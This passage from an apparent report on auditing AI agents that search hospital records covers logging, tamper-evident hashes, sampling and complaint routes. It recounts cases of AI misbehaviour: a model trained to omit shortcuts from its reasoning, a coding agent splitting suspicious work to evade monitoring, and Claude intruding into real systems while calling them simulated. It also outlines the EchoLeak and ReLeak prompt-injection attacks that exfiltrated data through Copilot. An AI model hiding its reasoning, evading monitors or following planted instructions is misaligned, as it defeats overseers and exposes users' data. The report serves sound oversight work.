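| Agent and model | Agent 7, model version tested in November 2026; Agent 2 passed it the task | A fault may affect every search by one version or chain of agents |
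| Task and authorisation | High potassium with no repeat test; authorisation 2027-01 | These determine which limits applied |
| Exact query | SELECT letter_id, text FROM letters WHERE patient = 481273 AND date > '2027-01-10' | The query may be wider than the reason suggests |
| Stated reason | Agent: "Check whether a letter arranges a repeat test" | The reviewer can compare it with the query |
| Basis in the task | Query 458,102 flagged this patient at 10:51 | This shows what led the agent to the patient |
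| Decision | Allowed automatically: flagged within 24 hours | A wrong rule needs a different remedy from a careless approver |
| Records matched | Letters 77120 and 77164 | The reviewer can find every patient a search touched |
| Entered the context | Letter 77120, version 1 | This is what the model read |
| Refused or withheld | Letter 77164, psychiatric record | Repeated refusals may reveal an attempt to get round a rule |
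| Left the context | To the nurses' list: patient number, potassium 6.4 mmol/L, 10 January, "no repeat test found" | The reviewer can follow the information to its recipients |
| Previous entry's hash | 9f3c…e17a | This helps to reveal later changes to the log |

The log needs separate fields for the records that matched the search, those that entered the model's context and those that appeared in its output. A pattern search might match 300 patients. The connector passes 40 of them to the model, which puts 12 on the nurses' list. The model has also read the records of the other 28, although they appear in no output.

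Shah and Kathrotia tested how much a log misses if it covers only tool calls. They introduced faults, such as an agent using an old approval twice, into 120 simulated runs. A log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7% of the faults, while one that also covered changes to the context, memory and summaries revealed 98.3%. Many of the faults arose between tool calls, so the difference in ordinary use is probably smaller.

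The log should include refusals because auditors need them to interpret the actions that follow. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, fails a policy check, rewrites the email and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the second attempt can't tell whether the agent was getting around the policy.

Fixed fields also make a log easier to search. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) present a logging system that stores each action under eight headings. When they searched a plain-text log for a particular policy check, they got 79 matches, only one of which was correct. Searching the corresponding field in their own system returned only that one.

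### Checking that nothing bypasses the log

Every path to the data must pass through a point that writes to the log. For the health service, these paths include previews, exports, cached copies, the hourly extract, requests to other agents, and filters like the one the FBI failed to log.

Logging software attached to the agent can't guarantee that every query is recorded. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a system that intercepts an agent's tool calls, decides whether to allow them and records each decision, but it misses any call that bypasses it. Bindschaedler and colleagues likewise state that their recorder protects the entries it receives but doesn't ensure that it receives every entry. *NovaFabric* (2026) recommends recording network traffic as well as what the agent's software logs.

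The health service could check its log as follows:

1. List every way that patient data can reach an agent, and name the point that logs each one.
2. Close all other routes. The database should accept agents' connections only through the gateway.
3. Each hour, compare the log with the database's own count of queries and rows. If the database counts 1,690 queries and the log has 1,667, staff must explain the other 23.
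4. Run test queries for invented patients through every path, and check that each one appears in the log with the right record identifiers.
5. Repeat the tests whenever someone adds a tool or updates the software.

The database administrators should count the queries, because the project team has an interest in the result. Reads from a cache don't add to the database's count, so the cache needs its own counter. Staff should also match individual queries, because a duplicate log entry can offset a missing one and leave the totals equal.

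One test query is enough to expose a path that never writes to the log, but detecting occasional failures takes more. If a path fails to log 5% of its queries at random, 60 test queries give about a 95% chance of catching at least one failure. At a 1% failure rate, the same chance requires about 300.

The gateway should open a log entry before each query runs and complete it afterwards, so that an unfinished entry reveals a crash or an interruption. Nian and colleagues point out that without such markers, an auditor can't distinguish a step that never happened from one that the system failed to record. If the gateway can't open an entry, it should refuse the search. A broken log would then halt the search for forgotten test results, so the health service needs a second place to write entries when the log fails.

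### Making changes to the log visible

Yuan and colleagues give an example in which text planted in customer feedback makes an agent send a database command that deletes a table called "audit_log". The health service should therefore keep its log on a separate system, where the gateway can add entries but neither the agents nor the project team can change them. That system's administrators, or someone who stole their passwords, could still change entries, but hashes make such changes detectable.

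A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In a hash chain, each entry's code also depends on the code before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *entry*ₙ)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of text. If someone alters entry 458,209, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 458,210. To hide the change, they must recalculate every later hash.

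Someone with full control of the log can rewrite entries and recompute the hashes that follow. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system with a hash-chained log, recommends copying the latest hash to outside storage that nobody can overwrite. The health service could send it to the regional health authority every hour. The service should also continue the chain when a computer restarts, because the guarantee in *Governed MCP* (2026), a similar system, covers only the period since the last restart.

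To check one entry against the outside copy, a reviewer would have to recalculate the chain from that entry onwards. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. Software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one code remains, called the root. If *a*₁ to *a*₄ are the hashes of four entries,

root = H(H(*a*₁ ‖ *a*₂) ‖ H(*a*₃ ‖ *a*₄))

To prove that the third entry is in the tree, the hospital gives the reviewer the entry and two hashes, *a*₄ and H(*a*₁ ‖ *a*₂). The reviewer calculates *a*₃ from the entry, combines it with the two hashes, and compares the result with the root that the authority received earlier. The reviewer doesn't need to see any other patient's entry.

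Proving that one entry is among the day's 40,000 takes 16 hashes. Each additional hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, from 32,768 with 15 hashes to 65,536 with 16. Proving that an entry is among a year's 14.6 million takes 24.

Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach adapted this method to growing logs in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) explains that Crosby and Wallach's "history tree" can also prove that one version of a log extends an earlier one. The regional authority could use such a proof to check that Tuesday's log still contains all of Monday's entries, unchanged and in the same order.

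Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these layers by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The table shows the share of changes each layer detected.

| Change | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Both, with roots stored outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

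The hash chain alone missed changes to the final entry because no later hash depended on it. A hospital can also produce two versions of a log, one for the regulator and one for a patient's lawyer, that are each internally consistent. Only a root hash stored elsewhere shows which version the hospital committed to at the time.

The protection adds little computing time or storage. The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds per entry, compared with 20.3 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. For the health service's 40,000 daily queries, that is about two seconds of computing and 20 megabytes a day, not counting long lists of patient identifiers. AEGIS added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per tool call, but this covers the whole process of intercepting a call and checking it for risks.

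Bindschaedler and colleagues stored their roots on a public blockchain, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 entries. A blockchain is useful when two organisations in a dispute have no third party they both trust, but a hospital that already answers to a regional authority doesn't need one. It matters more that the authority receives roots often, because an insider can still rewrite any entries added since the last root. If the hospital sends a root every hour, up to about 1,667 entries are exposed. Sending one after every 100 entries would give an insider less than four minutes to rewrite an entry.

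None of these methods can show that an entry was true when the gateway wrote it. If someone runs a search with credentials stolen from the follow-up team, the log will wrongly record that the team ran it. An attacker who takes over the gateway can invent every later entry, and the hashes will protect only the entries written before the takeover.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares a log from an organisation's own system to a flight crew's own logbook. It proposes adding proof, signed by the computer's hardware, of which system wrote the log, much as an aircraft carries a recorder sealed by its manufacturer. This would make it harder to replace the gateway's software unnoticed, but the genuine software can still record false information it is given.

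### How far to trust a stated reason

The agent's stated reason is especially hard to verify because it describes a purpose, not an event. Training can also make a model's written account a less accurate record of its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

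*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty seems to have taught the model to leave mentions of shortcuts out of its reasoning.

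This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model, and private reasoning differs from the reasons an agent writes in a log. But a hospital could create similar pressure without noticing. If staff retrain an agent, or keep rewriting its prompt, until its reasons satisfy reviewers, the reasons may become more convincing while the searches stay the same. Staff should judge changes to the agent by the records it retrieves.

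Developers also expect written reasoning to become less informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that stronger base models can do more without writing out their reasoning, and that further training can make models better at controlling what they write. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested models before release for the UK's AI Security Institute. Their *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the team expected.

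Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their log, partly because it may contain private information and its form varies between models. The health service can still log the model's one-line reason for a query, provided that reviewers treat it as a claim to check.

| Source of the reason | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The operator writes it | A person knows the purpose and is answerable for it | It covers a whole task, and a dishonest operator can lie |
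| The agent writes it | It is specific to each query | It may be a plausible invention, or repeat planted text |
| The gateway infers it from the task | It rests on facts that the agent can't edit | It shows that a search fits the rules, not why someone wanted it |

For routine searches, the inferred reason should count most. The log should still keep all three reasons and show where each came from, because disagreements between them are useful. If an agent writes that it is looking for a repeat test but its query asks for a home address, software can flag the mismatch without determining which one reflects the agent's aim. All three reasons can also match when a search is improper, such as when a dishonest operator picks a neighbour who has an overdue test.

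### The log as a sensitive data store

The specimen entry shows that patient 481273 has a psychiatric letter, even though the gateway kept that letter from the agent. A full log would show a thief which patients have which tests and which clinics write to them, so the log needs its own access rules. Reviewers and the data protection officer need to read it, but the agents, their operators and the project team don't. An operator who could read it might learn which searches attract attention. The system should also record every time someone reads the log.

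The entry records a letter's number and version instead of its text. A reviewer who needs the text can open the original, under the usual permissions, as long as the hospital keeps old versions of its records. This also saves space. Even if all 39,600 daily pattern searches returned 500 patients each, the identifiers would take only about 160 megabytes at eight bytes each.

Shah and Kathrotia suggest replacing some identifiers with keyed hashes, which nobody can calculate without a secret key. An ordinary hash of a patient number would give little protection, because a computer could quickly hash all 2 million numbers and look for a match. Bindschaedler and colleagues go further by encrypting each entry's content with a separate key, so an auditor investigating three entries out of 1,000 can receive only those three keys. However, the software derives all the keys in a batch from one shared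 key, and anyone who obtains that key can open the whole batch.

Full transcripts are the most sensitive part of the record. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that a less detailed log could contain only summaries or samples of an agent's behaviour. The health service could keep transcripts for all named-person searches and for a random sample of the rest, while still writing a log entry for every search.

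Deleting old entries would break the hash chain and look like tampering. The system in *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the sensitive content and building the chain from hashes of it. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content but keeps the hashes, so anyone can still verify the chain. It also adds an entry about the erasure. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose destroying encryption keys for the same purpose. They caution that GDPR compliance depends partly on whether someone could still link the remaining data to a person.

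A reasonable starting point is to keep transcripts for 90 days and entries for two years, which leaves time for complaints after a six-month authorisation ends. The hospital can keep the roots indefinitely, since they reveal nothing about patients.

### Legal duties to keep a log

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Organisations that use such systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the Act doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering. As of December 2026, the logging duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. Organisations that use other high-risk systems need to check whether the postponement the European Commission proposed covers them.

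The GDPR already applies, but it doesn't expressly require a log of each search. An organisation must keep its data secure and be able to show that it complies, which would be difficult for a large hospital without an access log. The regulation separately requires records of processing, but these need only general descriptions, such as the purposes and the types of data, not individual queries. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a Finnish bank, that people are entitled to learn when and why someone consulted their data, though not usually which employee did so. A hospital can tell people this about its agents' searches only if the log records the dates and purposes.

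In a 2008 human rights case, a Finnish nurse with HIV could not prove who had read her hospital records because the system showed only the five most recent consultations of a file, by department rather than by person. The judges said that a log of everyone who had opened her file would have put her in a better position before the national courts.

In the United States, HIPAA's security rule requires the organisations it covers to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic health information. They must also regularly review records such as audit logs. The rule doesn't specify which fields to log, and it doesn't require a recorded reason for each search. Organisations must keep required documentation for six years, but the rule doesn't expressly apply that period to every log entry.

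An explicit duty to examine the log is useful because organisations can collect logs without reviewing them. In the Swedish case at the European Court of Human Rights, Judge Pinto de Albuquerque noted that Sweden's data protection authority had criticised the signals agency in 2010, and again in 2016, for not adequately monitoring the logs meant to detect misuse of personal data (para. 15 of his opinion).

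## Reviewing searches afterwards and giving people a remedy

Reviewers cannot read 40,000 log entries a day, so they need to leave most of the checking to software and focus on the searches most likely to have gone wrong.

### A review programme in order

The health service could organise the work as follows:

1. Each hour, software compares every new entry with the authorisation. It also looks for patterns across entries, such as an agent that rewords a refused query until it succeeds.
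2. Each day, reviewers read every entry in the riskiest classes. These are the 400 named-person searches, which include the urgent ones that a doctor approved out of hours, and the first 20 queries of any new type.
3. Reviewers check a random sample of the remaining queries.
4. For each problem, they write a finding that states what went wrong, which patients it affected and what has to change. They check later that the change worked.
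5. Each month, they report their findings to the regional health authority, which can stop the deployment. The panel gets a copy, but it should not be the only recipient, because some findings will be about its own decisions.

The riskiest classes of search have to stay small, because nobody can fully review an exception that people use very often. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff opened about half of 100,000 patient records through an emergency route that bypasses the usual authorisation.

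The later check in step 4 matters because a correction may only partly work. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI, while monitoring its own coding agents, found one that had split up suspicious work so that no single step looked wrong. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged this and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

Reviewers should also act quickly. In *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022) studied 444 employees of an American hospital who had opened patients' records without permission. About half got a warning email the same night, and 2% of them did it again within the seven-month study. Of the rest, 40% did it again, nearly always with the same patient's record. One of the three authors worked for Protenus, a company that makes software for monitoring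 such access, but the difference is very large. A warning email might have the same effect on a dishonest operator, but it wouldn't fix a badly written query, which an agent may run another 1,300 times before the next day's review.

### What a random sample can find

Suppose 40 of the day's 40,000 queries are improper. A query picked at random then has a 99.9% chance of being proper, and the chance that 3,000 random checks all miss the improper ones is about

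0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05

The reviewers therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one improper query. If there is only one, they have a 7.5% chance (3,000/40,000) of finding it with the same sample size.

At two minutes each, 3,000 checks take 100 hours, which is far too much for one day. But if about 40 queries are improper every day, the reviewers can do 100 checks a day for a month and still have a 95% chance of finding at least one. This takes a little over three hours a day. The chance depends on the number of checks and the share of queries that are improper, and hardly at all on the total number of queries. Spreading the checks over a month makes a single improper query even harder to find, because the sample then covers only 3,000 of 1.2 million queries, or 0.25%.

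Random sampling is therefore good at finding repeated problems, such as an agent that regularly reads a field it doesn't need, but it rarely finds single events, such as one look at a neighbour's file. Even if 3,000 checks find nothing improper, the reviewers can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.1% of queries are improper, which could still mean nearly 40 a day.

Weighting the sample by risk helps reviewers catch a single improper search. Suppose they have time for 3,000 checks and use 400 of them to read every named-person search. If the improper search is a named-person search, they are certain to read it. If it is a pattern search, their chance of reading it falls only from 7.5% to 6.6%, because they still check 2,600 of the other 39,600. They should keep checking some of the others because the risk classes are only a guess about where problems will occur, and a dishonest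 operator who learns which searches get full review will use a different kind.

Reviewers need to account for the weighting of a sample when they estimate how common improper queries are. Suppose that over ten days they read all 4,000 named-person searches and find 20 improper ones, then check 1,000 of the 396,000 pattern searches and find one. Each pattern search in the sample represents 396 of the total, so the estimate is 416 improper queries out of 400,000, or about 0.1%. Ignoring the weighting and dividing 21 by 5,000 would give 0.42%. Almost all of the 416 comes from one improper pattern search, so the true rate could be very different.

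It is better for reviewers to pick single queries at random and open the rest of the task whenever one looks odd. Sampling whole tasks would make each query easier to understand, but it could miss improper queries, which often occur together in a few tasks. Suppose the day's 40 improper queries all belong to four of its roughly 3,150 tasks. If reviewers checked 3,000 queries by reading about 237 whole tasks, they would have only a 27% chance of including at least one of the four.

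### The false alarms of an automated reviewer

An automated reviewer, usually an AI model, can read every entry. Suppose it catches 95% of improper queries and wrongly flags 1% of proper ones. On a day with 40 improper queries, it produces

- 0.95 × 40 = 38 true alarms
- 0.01 × 39,960 ≈ 400 false alarms

People then have to examine about 438 alarms, of which about one in 12 is real. This takes more than 36 hours at five minutes each. On a day with only one improper query, the automated reviewer has a 95% chance of flagging it, compared with 7.5% for the random sample, but someone then has to recognise it among 400 false alarms.

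Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few improper queries. Halving the share of improper queries that the automated reviewer misses would add one true alarm a day, whereas halving its false-alarm rate would save human reviewers nearly 17 hours a day. A second check could reduce false alarms. If it keeps 95% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones, human reviewers get about 76 alarms a day, nearly half of them real. This works only if the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

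### What hospitals have learned from auditing staff

Hospitals have audited their employees' access to records for years. UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes how the American hospital group uses software to combine personnel data with the access log and flag staff who open the records of co-workers, relatives, neighbours or prominent people.

Such rules also flag many legitimate accesses. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (2018) analysed 8 million accesses from one week and found that five simple clinical reasons could explain 16–43% of the flagged ones. The rest may also have been legitimate, but someone would have had to investigate them.

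The privacy office at the University of Rochester Medical Center (URMC) in New York State uses Protenus's software. The office analysed 4,859 cases in five years and judged 30% of them to be privacy violations, according to URMC's *HIPAA Highlights* (2024). About 4% of the violations, or roughly 58, ended in dismissal. The 30% rate is much better than one in 12 and suggests that alarms can be worth a reviewer's time, but it doesn't show how many violations the software missed.

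Software can look for an explanation for each access, rather than for signs of suspicious access, and leave people to examine the accesses it can't explain. Fabbri and LeFevre tested this in *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) on about 4.5 million accesses from one week at the University of Michigan Health System. Their software searches the hospital's database for a chain of facts that connects the patient to the employee. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, and Nurse Nick works with Dr Dave, the chain explains why Nick opened Alice's file. The database did not record who worked together, so the software inferred it from which employees opened the same patients' files.

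The software explained more than 94% of accesses, but many of these were repeat accesses, which it explained by the employee's earlier access to the same file. An employee who snoops once would therefore have an explanation for every later access. When employees opened a file for the first time, an appointment, a visit or a document linking them to the patient explained only about 11% of accesses. Adding the working groups and data on tests, prescriptions and scans raised this to 73%, but these looser explanations also covered more of the fake accesses that Fabbri and LeFevre had mixed in, which paired employees and patients at random. A real snoop is more likely to look up a colleague from the same ward, and a loose explanation may well cover that access.

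Even if 94% of accesses were explained, about 270,000 a week would remain unexplained. An agent's searches should be easier to explain than a nurse's, because the log records which query led the agent to each patient. Software can check the laboratory database to see whether that patient had an abnormal result and no repeat test at the time. It should not accept an earlier access as an explanation. If 6% of the 400 named-person searches a day remained unexplained, reviewers would have 24 to investigate closely.

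Another approach compares people who do similar work. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a 2014 method that uses the behaviour of similar colleagues to predict which patients an employee would normally deal with. This approach suits agents well because they repeat the same tasks. If a scheduled search usually opens about 40 files a day and then opens 400, someone should find out why, even if there is an explanation for opening each file.

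### How well AI models review logs

*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (Gelman, Hastings and Kenley, 2025) tested two AI models on 385 artificial log messages, four of which showed signs of an insider threat. Both models found all four in each of three runs. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 also flagged about 10% of the ordinary messages and GPT-4o about 44%, so only about 9% of Sonnet's alarms and 2% of GPT-4o's were real. At Sonnet's rate, the health service would get about 4,000 false alarms a day. Both models are now old, and newer ones probably raise fewer false alarms. Finding all four threats also means little, since a model that misses half of all threats would still do so one time in 16.

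Breaking the judgement into steps seems to help. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) describes a system in which one model turns each group of ten log events into 17 specific signs of risk, and another tracks how these signs change over time. On a benchmark for insider threats, its best version scored 11.4 percentage points higher than the previous leading system on F1, a measure that combines the share of threats found with the share of alarms that are real. However, 46% of the groups in the test contained malicious activity. In a hospital, where almost all activity is legitimate, a much smaller share of alarms would be real. Alghamdi and colleagues also found it impractical to run the models on all 3.4 million groups, so the health service would need fixed checks that take little compute to select what a model reads.

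AI reviewers do better with narrow questions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three models with human reviewers on 200 cases of coding agents. The models agreed closely with people when checking the agents' file reading. They had trouble judging whether an agent had followed its instructions overall, because this meant keeping track of every action through a long log. A reviewing model should therefore answer questions such as "Did this query request a field outside the authorisation?" instead of "Was this task proper?"

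People also have to check the automated reviewer. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reports that researchers checked 150 random verdicts by an AI judge on agents' work and found 89.3% correct. The health service can check a random sample of its reviewer's alarms in the same way, but a random check of the queries that the reviewer passed will reveal very little. In the earlier example, the reviewer misses two improper queries among more than 39,500 that it passes, and 100 random checks would have only about a 0.5% chance of finding one. The staff should instead plant invented improper queries in the log, with labels that only they can see, and count how many the reviewer catches.

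The automated reviewer also can't flag queries that never reach it. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitoring leaves out less than 0.1% of its agents' traffic. At the health service, 0.1% would be 40 queries a day, which equals the total number of improper queries in the example.

Such a gap caused a serious miss at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In 2026 the company looked for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests where it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. But the AI agent it had used to find the relevant transcripts had missed a set of them. Staff discovered this in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, and the missing set contained a fourth incident.

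Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (about 1.9%). Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Reviewers at the health service should likewise start with the database administrators' count of all searches, and not let a model decide which records belong in the review.

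### Independence and powers

The people who review searches should not also approve them. The European Court of Human Rights criticised Sweden's inspectorate for having this kind of double role. If a small clinic has too few staff to separate the two jobs, it and a neighbouring clinic could review each other's searches.

Reviewers need to see the raw records. If the project team chooses what to send, reviewers will see only the searches that the team knows about and considers relevant. They may miss others, as the FBI's auditors missed the searches made with the filter. The health service's reviewers should have their own read-only access to the log, the transcripts and the patient database, and software should log the reviewers' searches too.

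METR's agreement with Anthropic is a useful model for outside reviewers. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. A hospital's contract should guarantee reviewers that time, so that the hospital cannot end an investigation that is going badly for it.

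Each decision should give reasons, such as "The agent could open this letter because it was written after the abnormal result", rather than just "No breach found". The patient and the operator can then see where the limit is, and either can challenge the decision. Publishing the decisions without patients' details would also help other hospitals with similar agents.

The reviewers also need the power to suspend a type of search, an agent or the whole deployment immediately, without the project team's consent. A suspension might last three days before the regional authority had to confirm or lift it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an example from AI training, in which the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were to remain paused until people had reviewed them.

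Suspending the agents puts patients at risk, because nobody is looking for forgotten test results. The health service should keep the fixed report on laboratory and appointment data ready as a substitute. Nurses can work through its longer list for a few days.

Reviewers should also be able to order deletion, including of copies the health service has sent to others. Deletion can destroy evidence a patient needs for a complaint, so the service should first remove the material from use and keep one sealed copy until the deadline for complaints has passed. If a doctor has already treated the patient because of an improper search, the record of that treatment has to stay.

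### Reviewers from the same developer

Anthropic used Claude to review transcripts of Claude. This is convenient because a developer's newest model may be the most capable reviewer available, and a hospital that already has a contract with one developer can avoid sending patients' data to another. However, it is unclear whether such a reviewer is independent.

A model used as a reviewer lacks some of the motives that make human reviewers lenient, but its developer has a commercial interest in a good result and controls its training. The more immediate problem is that related models may make the same mistakes. If an agent wrongly treats a cancelled blood test as a repeat test, a reviewer with similar training may do so too.

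When two models review the same searches, the second adds less the more its mistakes match the first's. Suppose each model misses 5% of improper queries. About 2.5 of every 1,000 improper queries get past both if their mistakes are unrelated, compared with 50 if they make exactly the same mistakes. Real pairs of models will fall somewhere in between. A model from another developer may help, but it could have learned the same mistakes from similar training data. The health service can measure how often their mistakes overlap by giving both models the same planted queries.

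The agent's account can also mislead a reviewer. In one of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. Anthropic later tested monitors that read the model's reasoning after the event. The monitors caught the other incidents but would have missed this one because they accepted the model's reasoning. A reviewing model at the health service, like the model that helps with approvals, should therefore reach its first verdict without seeing the agent's reasons.

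A model from the agent's developer can reasonably sort through millions of entries and suggest which ones people should read. The independent reviewers, however, should be people who choose the model, test it with planted queries and can overrule it, not the model itself.

### Patient access logs in four countries

Several countries let patients see who has opened their health records. *Nationwide citizen access to their health data* compared Denmark, Estonia and Australia in 2017 and found that patients in all three could read the activity log for their own records and report anything irregular.

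| Country | What patients can learn | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Activity on their record | A letter about accesses with no known treatment relationship, audits of a random sample, and a right to block information |
| Estonia | Which professional requested their data, when, and which document that person viewed | A right to close single documents or nearly the whole record |
| Australia | Activity on their record | Patients had to opt in when the study was done |
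| Norway | Who has opened their record or received information from it | They can be refused parts of the record in rare cases, such as a danger to life |

*A reference architecture for personal health data spaces* describes Estonia's log, and *Patient Use and Experience With Online Access to Electronic Health Records* describes the Norwegian rules.

A log that patients can read helps only those who check it and recognise a problem. Denmark's letters also reach patients who never check the log. When a general practitioner or specialist opens a record, software looks for a hospital admission, a payment to that practitioner or a referral to that specialist, and the patient gets a letter if it finds none of these. This will miss a doctor who treats the patient but opens the file out of curiosity, and it may alarm patients whose record was opened by a doctor covering for a colleague.

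The Danish audits find a few cases of abuse each year, some serious enough to lead to a criminal sentence. The small number may mean abuse is rare, or only that random samples seldom include isolated incidents.

None of these systems was designed for agents. A treatment relationship can explain why a doctor opened a file, but an agent has no such relationship. A patient who reads "Agent 7" in the log also learns less than one who reads a doctor's name. The entry needs to record which team gave the agent its task and why the search reached this patient's file.

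### Notice and an access report

The health service should tell all its patients in advance that agents search their records for forgotten test results, what the agents can read and how to complain. It should not message patients about each search, because they would soon ignore the messages. If the average pattern search matches 300 patients, the day's searches produce nearly 12 million matches, or about six per patient.

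Individual notice should go to two groups of patients. Those with a forgotten result will already be hearing from a nurse, and the nurse can explain how the result was found. Patients whose records an agent or operator searched improperly should get a letter with the reviewers' finding, even if nobody appears to have misused the information. Staff should first check how each patient wants to be contacted, since a letter about a sexual health record can do harm if a relative opens it.

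All other patients should be able to request an access report or read it online. A bare list of accesses is hard to understand, as Fabbri and LeFevre point out, because patients don't know the names of most people who handle their records. They propose adding a reason to each line, such as "Radiologist Ron reviewed Alice's x-rays for Dr. Dave". For an agent, an entry could read as follows:

> 12 January 2027, 10:55. An automated search for missed blood tests read one letter in your file because your potassium result of 10 January was high and we had no record of a repeat test. The follow-up nurses received your test result.

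Software can produce this report from the log entry without using a model to write any of it, which avoids invented explanations. The report should list each time an agent read part of the patient's file or passed something on. It can group the searches that only matched the record, for instance "180 searches for missed tests matched your record in January, and no agent read it".

The report can reveal which clinics a patient attends, so patients should be able to ask for a paper copy and to hide the report from anyone who shares their login, such as a partner who helps them book appointments.

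### Complaints without notice

Some people will never get a notice, because the reviewers missed the search or the log didn't record it. The complaint route should therefore be open to anyone who suspects a problem, even without proof. The regional authority could set up a complaints body of the kind the European Court of Human Rights wanted for secret surveillance. It could serve all the region's hospitals, with members who neither approve nor review searches.

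Suppose a patient believes that a former partner who works at the hospital has used an agent to read her file. When she complains, the review body immediately stops the automatic deletion of her log entries and transcripts, because the health service keeps transcripts for only 90 days. An investigator looks up every search that touched her record, whoever ran it, and compares the log with the database's own records to check for missing entries. The former partner can respond to the evidence. The review body then tells her what it found and why, and can order the hospital to delete copies, inform recipients, suspend the operator's access or, if the law allows it, pay compensation.

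Complaints from people who are not patients are harder to handle. A letter may mention a patient's brother and his drinking. Because the log identifies searches by patient, it will not show that an agent read about the brother. To answer his complaint, the investigator would have to search the letters for his name, which is itself a named-person search. The investigator should get the brother's consent, have someone else approve the search, and tell the brother only about the passages that concern him, because the rest of each letter belongs to the patient's confidential record.

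The complaints body should also hear from patients whom an agent failed to find. A man whose dangerous potassium result nobody followed up may have a stronger grievance than someone whose letter an agent read unnecessarily. To investigate his complaint, the body needs the log to show whether the search covered his record, which rule excluded him and whether that rule excluded other patients.

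## Testing the safeguards against attackers and dishonest operators

Three of the six threat models involve someone who deliberately tries to misuse the agent: an outsider who plants instructions in text the agent reads, a thief who obtains its credentials, and an operator who wants to look somebody up.

### An email that nobody opened

The first attacker can send the organisation a message or document but has no account on its systems. This attacker tries to get private records sent outside the organisation.

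Researchers have shown several times that attackers could use planted instructions to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes the first case, in which the attacker only had to send one email. Copilot read the email while answering a question and put confidential data into the web address of an image. The user's email or chat program then fetched the image automatically, which sent the data out through a Microsoft domain that the security settings allowed. The attack also got past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions.

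On 3 December 2026 the same research team, now at the security company Cato Networks, published three more attacks on Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) explains how they worked. The attacker hid instructions in an email, which the victim never opened. The next time the victim asked an ordinary work question, Copilot pulled the email into its context and followed the instructions. In the first attack, Microsoft's Bing service fetched an image whose address contained the stolen data. In the second, Copilot saved a document with a similar link, which Microsoft's own software later processed. In the third, Copilot ran code that sent the data out of an environment meant to have no network access.

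Cato knows of no affected customers, and Microsoft has fixed all three flaws. Two went unfixed for at least 83 days after the researchers reported them.

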